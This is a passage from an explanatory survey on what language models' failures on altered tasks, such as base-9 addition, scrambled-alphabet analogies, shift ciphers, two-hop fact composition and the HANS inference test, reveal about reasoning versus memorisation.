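| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Comprehension check | 98 | 90 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

A model might fail in base 9 only because it ignored or misunderstood the instruction. The comprehension check tests for this by having the model give the number that follows a given one. In base 9, 30 comes after 28, so a model has to carry correctly to pass. GPT-4 passed 90% of the time, so ignoring or misunderstanding the instruction doesn't explain most of its failures at addition. The contrast was sharper in chess, where GPT-4 always gave the correct starting positions of the swapped pieces, but its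 accuracy at judging openings fell from 88% to 54%, when guessing would score 50%. The failures of weaker models are less informative. Claude, for example, got under half of the base-9 checks right.

Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. GPT-4 did worse on the variants in every task, but usually better than chance, and the problems that were easier for it under the normal rules were mostly easier under the changed ones too. As evidence of memorisation, the paper cites the fall in step-by-step accuracy when numbers grew from two digits to four, from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9.

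That comparison is better evidence for a memorised routine than for memorised answers. Base 10 has only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model could plausibly store their sums. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model that adds 83% of them correctly must be computing something. "Reciting" can therefore mean either recalling an answer or running a procedure that assumes base 10, and a low score in base 9 doesn't show which of these the model is doing.

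GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 39% to 88% after it saw 16 solved sums, with no change to its parameters. The model could therefore already carry out most of the procedure, although the examples also showed it the steps to follow. The 39% score is much better evidence of which procedure the model used when given only an instruction than of which procedures it could run.

### Could the variants just be harder?

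Addition in base 9 or base 11 might be harder than in base 10 for any system, because sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and base 11 has an extra digit to learn. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

But difficulty alone predicts the wrong ranking of the variants. Base 16 has six unfamiliar digits and is the furthest from base 10, yet GPT-4 did much better in base 16 than in base 9 or 11, with or without step-by-step work. Base 8 was the easiest variant when the model answered at once. Familiarity explains these results more easily, since programmers use bases 8 and 16 and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. It also fits the guitar results, where GPT-4 did best on the retuned guitar when the tuning was drop D, a popular alternative.

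*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) separates the two more directly. It gave models the formal rules of a small programming language and asked them to work out what programs would do. One variant swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that + might mean subtraction, and another replaced the operators with unfamiliar symbols. Both required models to follow the supplied rules instead of habit, but swapping the meanings reduced accuracy far more. Evidently a symbol's old meaning interferes with its new one. Difficulty with new rules can't easily explain the gap, since unfamiliar symbols need new rules too. However, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) found especially poor performance in both conditions, so using unfamiliar symbols doesn't remove the difficulty.

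People may also do worse on unfamiliar versions. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but suggested that people could adapt given enough time. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out that people reason more reliably when a problem's content supports the logically correct answer. A drop on unfamiliar material shows that familiar content affects the result, but if any drop proved that a system lacked general reasoning, people would lack it too. To infer more, researchers need to know how large a drop each rival mechanism would produce, and comparing models with people can help them estimate this.

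### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

Letter-string analogies provided such a comparison. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they reported that GPT-3 did better overall and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

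Critics replied that the training data probably contained many similar strings. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reordered up to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each problem. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while three GPT models did much worse with the altered ones. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75% and the best model 49%. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, so they had understood the new order.

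The difference shrank as the analogies got harder. On the hardest ones, people scored 26% and GPT-4 scored 20%, and the alphabet had little effect on either score. This doesn't show that the models had become as flexible as people, because a variant can reveal a loss only if the solver could do the original, and here both people and models mostly failed the originals.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accepted that GPT-4 failed on scrambled alphabets but attributed this to poor counting rather than an inability to reason by analogy. To solve such a problem, a model must find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which requires counting, and language models count badly. The researchers tested this explanation by letting GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 used the code to look up positions,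 without being told to, and matched people's accuracy. It did equally well with a second scrambled alphabet that the researchers had made up, so it probably hadn't memorised the problems.

The errors fit this diagnosis too. In some problems the letters moved two places instead of one. When GPT-4 had to extend a sequence this way, it got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine it assumed a step of one without using code to check the spacing. It did check in the tenth and got it right.

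Many other errors followed a sensible rule that the researchers hadn't intended. If *adcbe* becomes *abcde*, the rule might be "sort the letters" or "swap the second and fourth". Sorting *mjkli* gives *ijklm*, while swapping its second and fourth letters gives *mlkji*. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 followed an alternative rule that fitted the example, which is close to the proportion in people. Counting those answers as failures of analogy underestimates the ability being tested.

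The experiment still didn't isolate counting. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it had no code, but it could write out its reasoning at length when it did, so either the code or the written reasoning might have helped. A cleaner test would use a prompt that gives every letter's position, or allow written reasoning without code.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's results is harder to explain by counting. They used puzzles in which the solver fills a gap in a three-by-three grid of digits. When they moved the gap from its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly. In a separate check, GPT-4 could identify the gap's position every time. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, so it wasn't failing on everything new. A model's training rewards continuing a pattern from left to right, which works when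 the gap is at the end, but filling a gap in the middle requires the model to use what comes afterwards.

The two sides were partly arguing about different components. A model might infer the general rule "replace the last letter with its successor" but have memorised that *m* follows *l*. It would then solve problems that use the ordinary alphabet and fail those that use a scrambled one, as GPT-4 did without code. The critics would be right that it relied on a memorised sequence, but it could still form analogies, as Webb and colleagues argued. A single accuracy score can't show which component failed.

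The best models no longer fail this test. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb and colleagues' problems to five newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, scored 99% when the letters moved one place and 97% when they moved two. People scored 51.5% on the two-place problems in the earlier study. GLM-5.3 did worst, scoring 59% and 30%. Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, and the problems had been public for years, so the result would be more convincing if it held with a new alphabet.

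Even so, GPT-4's failure clearly did not show a limit on language models in general. Some of the remaining failures also need careful interpretation. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 3% on two-place problems that asked it to repair a sequence containing a wrong letter, but Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer. When Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten problems of this type, all ten of its answers were wrong by that standard, but each followed a valid alternative rule.

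### Predicting failures from training

The studies so far began with a task and looked for a convention to change. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, began with the way developers train models. A model learns mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text, so it should be better at producing probable text than improbable text, even in a task where probability ought to be irrelevant. They made three predictions about accuracy:

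- It will be lower on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones.
- It will be lower when the right answer is an improbable piece of text.
- It will be lower when the input is improbable, though this effect will be weaker.

Shift ciphers test all three. They move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns *How* into *Ipx*. Decoding moves every letter back, and the procedure is the same for any shift and any message. People in online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common on the Internet as a shift of 2. GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 13 far better than messages with a shift of 2.

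To test the second prediction, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and changed the message. One ordinary sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made it less probable by replacing some words with others of the same length, and then much less probable by shuffling the words, which produced "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

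This comparison avoids much of the difficulty objection, because a letter-by-letter method takes the same steps for both kinds of sentence. McCoy and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable that answer is as text. The second factor doesn't matter if decoding is perfect, because only one answer fits, but it can decide the outcome if decoding is imperfect. Suppose the right sentence fits the message 20 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 50 times as probable in English. The product of the two factors is then larger for the wrong sentence, by a ratio of 50 to 20. If decoding were precise enough to make the right sentence fit 10,000 times better, its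 product would be larger by 200 to 1.

The gap between 51% and 13% is evidence that GPT-4 decodes imprecisely and has a bias toward likely text, not that it has no decoding procedure. Nobody could guess the sentence about the jungle of dogs, so a model that recovers even 13% of such sentences must be using the letters. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that the models can't do them. They add that a model need not calculate the two factors separately. Their theory describes the problem a model has to solve and predicts where it will fail, but many different internal procedures could produce those failures.

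In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model with extra training to reason at length before answering. This second training objective made o1 a useful test of the theory. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues found that o1 did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words as accurately as from the first. But its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On shift ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

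o1 could score the same on the rare and common versions of a task and still handle them differently. It scored close to 100% on many of these tasks, which left little room for a difference to show. When McCoy and colleagues made one task harder by asking o1 to sort lists in which every word began with *i*, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also generated far more tokens of hidden reasoning for the rare acronyms than for the common ones, though it got 99.9% and 100% of them right.

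The extra tokens suggest that a model may get both the common and the rare version right by using a fast routine for the first and a slow one for the second. Accuracy alone would then look like evidence for one general procedure. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) studied prompts that a model generates to guide itself and found that they helped most with uncommon shifts. It suggests this is because the prompts spell out what to do when a letter moves past the end of the alphabet. If so, part of the failure on rare shifts comes from a missing step in a procedure the model can otherwise follow.

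### Databases that contradict the facts

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, applied the same idea to recalled facts. They took a database of football players, clubs and transfers and made a second version that kept the links between tables but changed facts such as countries' capitals and players' nationalities. They then asked 214 matched pairs of questions, with instructions to use only the tables supplied. The changed convention is that the tables determine the correct answer, even where they contradict the real world.

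About a third of the questions could be answered from one row of one table. Others required a join, which means combining rows from several tables, for example to find a player's club and then the club's country. The hardest also involved sorting events by date, counting or comparing. The table shows how many percentage points the four strongest models lost when the facts changed. A negative number means they did better.

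| | Lookup | Joins | Joins with dates or comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −1.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6 | 20.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −1.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 |

On lookup questions, these models could read a false capital from a table and report it, so remembered facts didn't always override the table. The losses appeared when the models had to carry a false value through further steps. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge as the reasoning gets harder. The larger losses on joins than on lookups support this, but only GPT-5.4-Mini lost even more on the hardest questions. The other three models lost less on those than on ordinary joins. The counts are also small, with GPT-5.4-Mini's loss of 18.9 points coming to 14 questions out of 74.

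The recall hypothesis more specifically predicts that the wrong answers will be the real-world facts. Wang and Liu read many of the models' explanations and found some that referred to real-world knowledge. They have not yet counted how often the wrong answers match the original database, or asked the same questions without any tables to see which facts each model can recall. Without these checks, we can't rule out that some of the losses are ordinary mistakes in following the joins.

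### Inside a model doing off-by-one addition

All of this evidence is behavioural, and it leaves three possibilities open. A model given a variant might recite what it learned about the familiar version, use a general procedure that accepts the new convention, or combine a familiar procedure with another part that makes the adjustment. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, examined models' activations on a variant simple enough to distinguish these possibilities. They gave a model examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. A model that recites ordinary addition will answer 6, while one that has picked up the pattern will answer 7.

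All six models they tested learned to add the extra 1, and did so more reliably with more examples. Two were nearly perfect after eight examples. Most of the analysis of the models' internals used Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. Each attention step has several attention heads that work independently. Ye and colleagues traced which heads influenced the answer by patching in activations from a run on ordinary sums. They found three groups of heads, and propose that these work as follows.

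1. At the equals sign in "1 + 1 =", the early layers compute the ordinary answer, 2. The next token is 3. Heads in the first group, which attend to the previous token, register the mismatch.
2. At the final equals sign, heads in the second group attend to the earlier answers, collect this information and add an instruction that amounts to "plus one". Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads.
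3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary answer to produce 7.

The strongest evidence concerns the second group. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 got 86% of off-by-one sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six function induction heads with what the same heads produced on ordinary sums, that score fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Transferring the heads' output to a prompt where the model only had to repeat a digit shifted its preference towards the next digit up. No head produced this shift alone. One mainly favoured the next digit up, for instance, while another suppressed the original.

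These results support the third possibility. Gemma-2 kept its usual method of addition (examined in a later section) and applied a separate correction. The same six heads also contributed when the model had to add 2 instead of 1, shift letters in a cipher, or give the letter after the correct one in a multiple-choice quiz, so the correction is not specific to addition. In the cipher and the quiz, the model still got some answers right without these heads, so other components must also contribute.

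The replacement experiment used activations from a prompt full of ordinary sums, so it may have pushed the model towards normal addition instead of only removing the instruction to add 1. The transfer to a different prompt is independent evidence that the heads carry the correction. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit doesn't fully reproduce the model's behaviour and that they didn't analyse the role of the MLPs. They found the same three groups in three other models, though less clearly in one of them.

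A model can do base-8 addition by adding in base 10 and then correcting the result, but this method can fail because the correction depends on the units digits.

| Units digits add up to | Example in base 8 | Same sum in base 10 | Correction needed | Gemma-2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | None | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | Both digits | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | Units digit only | 14% |

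Gemma-2 usually left the base-10 answer as it was. It could learn "always add 1" from examples, but mostly failed to learn "add 2 to the units if they reach 8". When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' output, the model gave the base-10 answer in every case.

An overall accuracy score would have hidden this. Of the 64 possible pairs of units digits in base 8, 36 need no correction, 13 fall in the second row and 15 in the third. Gemma-2's rates would give it about 59% on random sums in which only the units can carry. A model that always added in base 10 would score 56%. Someone who saw only the 59% might credit Gemma-2 with a partial grasp of base 8, when almost all of its correct answers are base-10 answers that are also correct in base 8.

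Nobody has shown that GPT-4 adds in base 9 by the same method. If it does, its errors should occur mainly in sums where a column reaches nine, and they should often be the base-10 answers. This hypothesis also changes the objection about difficulty. If a model handles a variant by correcting its answer to the familiar version, the extra step makes the variant harder for that model. Wu and colleagues noticed the same thing with melodies, which a musician can transpose by first recalling the tune in its usual key. A general procedure would not need this step, so the added difficulty would be evidence about the mechanism if researchers could show that it came from the correction and not from the task.

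## What does failure on new combinations of known parts show?

A compositional split tests a model on new combinations of parts that all occurred in training. Unlike base-9 addition, it doesn't change the task's conventions. In COGS, a benchmark that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, models translate English sentences into logical formulas. The training sentences use "hedgehog" only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", though other nouns also occur as objects. The test includes sentences where "hedgehog" is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog".

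A model should translate the new sentence correctly if it has learned what "hedgehog" means and how objects combine with verbs, but fail if it has stored larger patterns in which "hedgehog" is always the subject. Researchers have therefore often taken failure as evidence that a model stored such patterns instead of learning the parts and a rule for joining them.

### SCAN, COGS and the details of training

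Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, the artificial commands described earlier, in 2018. In one of their tests, recurrent networks (an older type that reads one token at a time) learned "jump" only as a one-word command, but practised other verbs in longer commands such as "walk twice". The best network got 1.2% of the longer commands with "jump" right. When they held back "turn left" instead, the best network scored 90%. Its training still included commands such as "walk left", which call for a left turn before the step, so it had produced that action in many contexts. In these tests, failure depended heavily on how the training data had presented the held-back part.

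Transformers did little better on COGS at first, translating nearly all the ordinary test sentences correctly but at most about 35% of the new combinations. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber raised that score to 81%, mainly by changing details such as how they scaled the input numbers, how they encoded position and when they stopped training. These changes barely affected accuracy on ordinary test sentences, so anyone who used that accuracy to choose the settings would have missed their effect.

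Their result undermines conclusions about transformers in general, but not necessarily about the models that failed. A model that scored 35% may have stored whole patterns, while another with the same basic design and better settings learned the parts.

The new score also obscures the part of the test that remains unsolved. COGS tests 21 kinds of new combination. Eighteen put a familiar word in a new role, and the other three need a new sentence structure, such as deeper nesting. A model that solved only the 18 would score 86%. Wu, Manning and Potts argued in *ReCOGS* (2023) that some of the hardest failures came from incidental features of the formulas, since models did better when the same meanings were written in a different notation.

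### Matching pieces of a computation

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed more specifically that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of the computation to pieces that appeared in their training data, without learning a general method for carrying out the steps. They tested multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers.

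They represented each problem as a graph of intermediate results. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 gives 63, 7 × 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 makes 34, and the answer is 343. This let them count how often each partial computation had occurred in training. Fine-tuned GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems like those it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples spelled out every step. In multiplication and the list task, the partial computations behind right answers had occurred in training more often than those behind wrong ones.

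The frequency result fits the claim, but it is only a correlation. Common partial computations may also be easier, for instance because they involve zeros, in which case a general but error-prone procedure would produce the same pattern. Dziri and colleagues themselves give another possible explanation for the failure on larger problems. Small independent errors accumulate over many steps, so accuracy can fall even when the procedure is sound, as it did for Adder C.

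The written steps provide better evidence. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of their correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. A model that relied on its working would normally have carried the mistake into the answer. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised such products during their original training. The models might instead have computed the answers internally, separately from the written steps. The researchers could not check because they had no access to the models' activations.

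They also argued that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks. Later evidence counts against that interpretation because the failures are not unique to transformers. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) reports failures on multiplication and the house puzzle by state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

Whether a transformer fails can also depend on its training data. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained models to find routes through networks of points. A model trained on random networks did badly when it had to look many steps ahead, even at distances in its training data, because such examples were rare. When every distance was equally common, a transformer could learn to search almost perfectly over that range. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), models that were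 nearly perfect on random networks scored almost zero on networks made of two separate chains. The researchers attributed this failure to heuristics, but concluded that transformers can learn an algorithm for the task from the right data.

In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a small transformer to copy repeated sequences. When trained on fewer than about 740 different sequences, it did not learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps, though it could memorise a small set.

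### Combining two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, so they knew what the models had seen and could examine the models' activations. Suppose a model has learned that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben's birthplace is Cork. In two-hop composition, it must complete "the birthplace of Ada's teacher is" without first writing "Ben". Each lookup is a hop, and Ben, who links the two lookups, is the bridge entity.

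Their artificial world had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The models trained on all 40,000 facts individually and on two-hop questions built only from 95% of them, the combined facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, never appeared in a two-hop question in training, much as "jump" never appeared in a longer command. The in-distribution test used new pairs of combined facts, and the out-of-distribution test used pairs of isolated facts.

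After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right but had never exceeded 9.2% on new pairs of combined facts. With about 50 times as much training, it came close to 100%. Researchers call it grokking when a model generalises long after memorising its training data. The model still scored zero on isolated facts after 2 million steps.

The number of two-hop examples per fact, not the total amount of data, determined how long the delay lasted. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new pairs before it had finished memorising.

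Dziri and colleagues had also tried extended training on multiplication, but 60 passes through the data, which cost about $50,000, brought no improvement on larger problems. Wang and colleagues' main model needed more than 1,000 passes to master new pairs of combined facts, so 60 may have been too few. But that model still scored zero on isolated facts, which shows that more training does not fix every failure.

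In a second task, the model compared two entities, for example by saying which was older. This also required very long training, but the model then succeeded with isolated facts as well as combined ones. From its behaviour alone, we might conclude that it had learned a general rule for comparison but not for composition.

### Why the second hop fails

Wang and colleagues traced both computations in their eight-layer model with activation patching and the logit lens, which reads a layer's activations as though they were the model's final output. After the long training, the model answered the question about Ada's teacher's birthplace, with the words in the order Ada, teacher, birthplace, roughly as follows.

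1. At "teacher", the first five layers look up Ada's teacher and hold the result, Ben.
2. At "birthplace", the same layers keep the relation available for later.
3. The last three layers combine Ben with "birthplace" and look up Cork.

The model has therefore learned separate facts and a way to join them, but for isolated facts it lacks the information needed in step 3. When a question names Ben directly, the lower layers can look up his birthplace. In the two-hop question, the model identifies Ben only after those layers have run. Because activations only pass upward through the layers, the model needs a second copy of the fact in its upper layers.

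Two-hop training favors storing a second copy of each fact used in the second hop. Training on single facts doesn't, because the copy in the lower layers already produces the right answer. A fact trained only on its own is therefore missing from the layers where the second hop takes place.

Comparison avoids this problem because the question names both entities. The lower layers can look up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only have to compare them. The model therefore needs only one copy of each fact, even if that fact never appeared in a comparison during training. Composition also combines two facts, but it can't begin the second lookup until the first is finished.

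The same account explains the delay. With 7.2 two-hop examples per combined fact, a model that memorises everything must store the 40,000 single facts and another 273,600 two-hop answers. The two-step procedure needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the two-step procedure because it stores less, but the model learns to memorise first. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, as it should if this explanation is right.

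These findings confirm the whole-pattern inference only for the stage when the model had just finished memorising. At that stage, the activations that held Ben had very little effect on the answer, so the model was probably linking the whole question directly to its answer. Later it used the two-step procedure, so the inference was wrong for that stage. The model scored zero on isolated facts at both stages, so that failure could not distinguish the two mechanisms, but the test on new pairs of combined facts did.

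### Which hop contains the new fact?

If the missing copy causes the failure, an isolated fact should work in the first hop and fail in the second. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the hops separately and found this pattern. The researchers also removed selected facts from the second hop of every training question but kept them in the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second hop, but its performance on other questions didn't change. A general weakness at combining facts would not produce such a specific failure.

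Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, refined the explanation of what the upper layers lack. When a model learns a single fact, its upper layers take part, but the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn to turn that answer into output rather than to work it out from an entity and a relation. In support, they found that a linear formula predicted the final activations from those at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. They also substantially improved the second hop by training only the upper layers to look up isolated facts from internal activations, without any new two-hop questions.

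Another solution is to share parameters between layers. If the upper four layers use the same parameters as the lower four, a fact learned in either set is available in both. Wang and colleagues found that this let their model combine isolated facts, though only slowly. The table shows the results for Zhang and colleagues' models.

| First fact | Second fact | Separate layers | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
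| Combined | Combined | Near 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Combined | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared looped models, which share layers in this way, with an ordinary eight-layer model that did the same amount of computation. The looped models first memorised their training data, then learned to combine familiar facts in new ways, and much later learned to combine isolated facts. The ordinary model never reached the last stage. It found the bridge entity in questions about isolated facts, as the missing-copy account predicts, but failed at the second hop.

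### The right fact in the wrong form

Making the fact available at the second hop isn't always enough. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, used a harder test in which the isolated facts were about a separate set of entities that never appeared in two-hop training questions. A looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about entities from the two-hop training questions, but only 8.3% of those about the separate set. After the model's first pass, the logit lens almost always identified the correct bridge entity, and the same layers could recall every individual fact in one pass.

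What differed was the form in which the bridge entity reached the second pass. A model represents each input token by a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and it had learned its single facts from these embeddings. The activations for the bridge entity pointed in a rather different direction. Fu and colleagues therefore mixed them with the embedding of whichever entity the logit lens identified:

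$$h'=(1-\alpha)h+\alpha e$$

Here h is the original activations, e is the rescaled embedding, and α is the embedding's share of the mixture. With α at 0.1, accuracy on the isolated facts rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with α around 0.5 it approached 100%. This involved no retraining and no new facts, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed, although its behaviour alone would have suggested that it could barely compose.

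Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, show how much such results depend on training. Their plain looped model almost never combined isolated facts when it had only 2 or 4 two-hop examples per fact, while other studies had found success with about 7 or 13. They then built three looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second pass as an embedding. Two of these became almost perfect when trained only on the final answers.

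However, language models train to predict every token, and the gains did not last under this training. One design's average accuracy on isolated facts peaked at 78% and ended at 49%. The model still found the bridge entity and answered the single facts correctly, but it increasingly failed to complete the second hop. A researcher who tested only the final version would have missed an ability the model had shown earlier.

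Ordinary transformers can succeed too. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the separate layers and changed how the training data presented single facts. They showed every fact both in the usual format and with a filler token in front, so that its relation occupied the same position as the second relation in a two-hop question. The model eventually answered all the test questions about isolated facts correctly, without training on any two-hop questions that used them.

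This overturns the conclusion that ordinary transformers cannot do the task, at least in a small artificial world of 200 entities. It also suggests that having a fact in the right position may not be enough. The model failed when Venuto and Venuto gave only the isolated facts in the new format, but succeeded when the combined facts also appeared in that format, perhaps because the combined facts linked the new format to the two-hop procedure.

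### Delayed success without the expected circuit

Wang and colleagues' model acquired its two-step procedure during grokking, but He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found that such a procedure and a late jump in accuracy can occur separately in models that share parameters across layers. They added training questions that used the previously isolated facts in both hops. The model then learned to combine those facts without the long delay, and whenever it answered correctly, the researchers found the bridge entity in its middle layers using the logit lens.

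When the added questions used those facts only in the second hop, accuracy on the test questions still jumped late in training. But this time the logit lens did not show the correct bridge entity in the model's hidden states as it answered. Judged by accuracy alone, the jump looked like grokking, but the model seemed to have learned something else.

The logit lens cannot establish that by itself. Ye, Yao and colleagues found that it identified the bridge entity in 92% of cases while their model was still only memorising, so the lens has the same weakness as a probe. A model might also use a bridge entity that the lens can't detect. Patching gave them better evidence. They moved the activations for a bridge entity from one question into another and checked whether the model gave the answer that belonged to the new entity. The model did so only after it had begun to generalise.

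He and colleagues also taught each model 2,000 new facts and asked two-hop questions that mixed new facts with old ones. The models in which the lens had found the bridge entity could use a new fact in the first hop straight away. The model without a readable bridge entity memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them. This difference had not shown up in the original test, where its accuracy was similar to that of the other models.

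Even the more successful models failed when the new fact belonged in the second hop, although they found the right bridge entity. A missing copy of the fact in the upper layers can't explain this, because these models use the same parameters for both hops. The bridge entity may reach the second hop in an unsuitable form, as it did in Fu and colleagues' model. Mixing in the bridge entity's embedding would test that explanation.

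## What does failure after small or irrelevant changes show?

A model can fail on a new combination of familiar parts because the combination requires something that the old problems didn't. To avoid this, researchers can start from a problem the model already solves and apply a perturbation, a small change that should leave the right answer, or the way to reach it, the same. If a pupil can work out how many apples Sophie has but not how many Ravi has, the pupil's method depends on the name, which a correct method would ignore. Likewise, if a perturbation makes a model fail, the model's mechanism responds to something that the correct procedure ignores.

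What a failure shows depends on the change. If the model fails when the wording, names or layout change, it may have relied on the phrasing of the original question. New numbers change the answer but not the steps, so a failure could mean that the model had memorised the old answer, or just that the new arithmetic is harder. Adding an irrelevant sentence tests whether the model can tell which information matters. A model that fails might be using every number in the question in its calculations, or it might have interpreted the added sentence as a hint about what the question meant.

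A single changed answer is weak evidence of any of these. Suppose a model has a sound method but slips on 10% of problems, and changing the names only changes which problems it gets wrong. It first solves 90 of 100 problems. After the change, it gets about 9 of those 90 wrong but solves about 9 of the 10 it missed before. Someone who counted only the new errors would conclude that the names matter, although the score is still 90. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which made 677 pairs of school maths problems by swapping names or rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars", counts only changes from right to wrong as "flips". If a model relies on the original wording, more answers should go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

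### HANS and its three named heuristics

Researchers can also make a small change that should matter and check whether the model's output changes. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it contains the same words. A model that classifies both sentences as implying that the actor paid the judge has not accounted for the difference in word order.

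McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS from such cases. It tests natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of examples, had learned to output "yes" when any of three conditions was met.

| Heuristic | Says yes if the second sentence | Example it gets wrong |
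|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

The suspicion was reasonable because 2,158 examples in MNLI's training data fitted the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence but not the second, so a model could classify them correctly with another shortcut.

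For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence patterns on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples of each pattern. A model that uses the heuristic should score close to 100% on the first five patterns and close to 0% on the other five, a split that the difficulty of the sentences alone would not explain.

All four models tested showed the selective pattern, including BERT, a transformer that was among the best at the time. The models were nearly perfect where the heuristics worked and mostly scored below 10% where the heuristics failed, when guessing would score 50%. People recruited online found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%). One of the models, DA, receives no information about word order, so it cannot tell the two sentences about the judge apart. Its design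 therefore independently confirms part of what its failures suggest.

HANS is less useful for showing which of the three heuristics a model uses. Every complete unit of a sentence is also a run of consecutive words from that sentence, and every such run contains only words from the sentence. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore fail all three parts of the test. BERT's results didn't neatly fit any single rule. It correctly rejected 39% of inferences like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist, so the actor saw the doctor", but none of those that swapped subject and object.

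### One hundred copies of BERT

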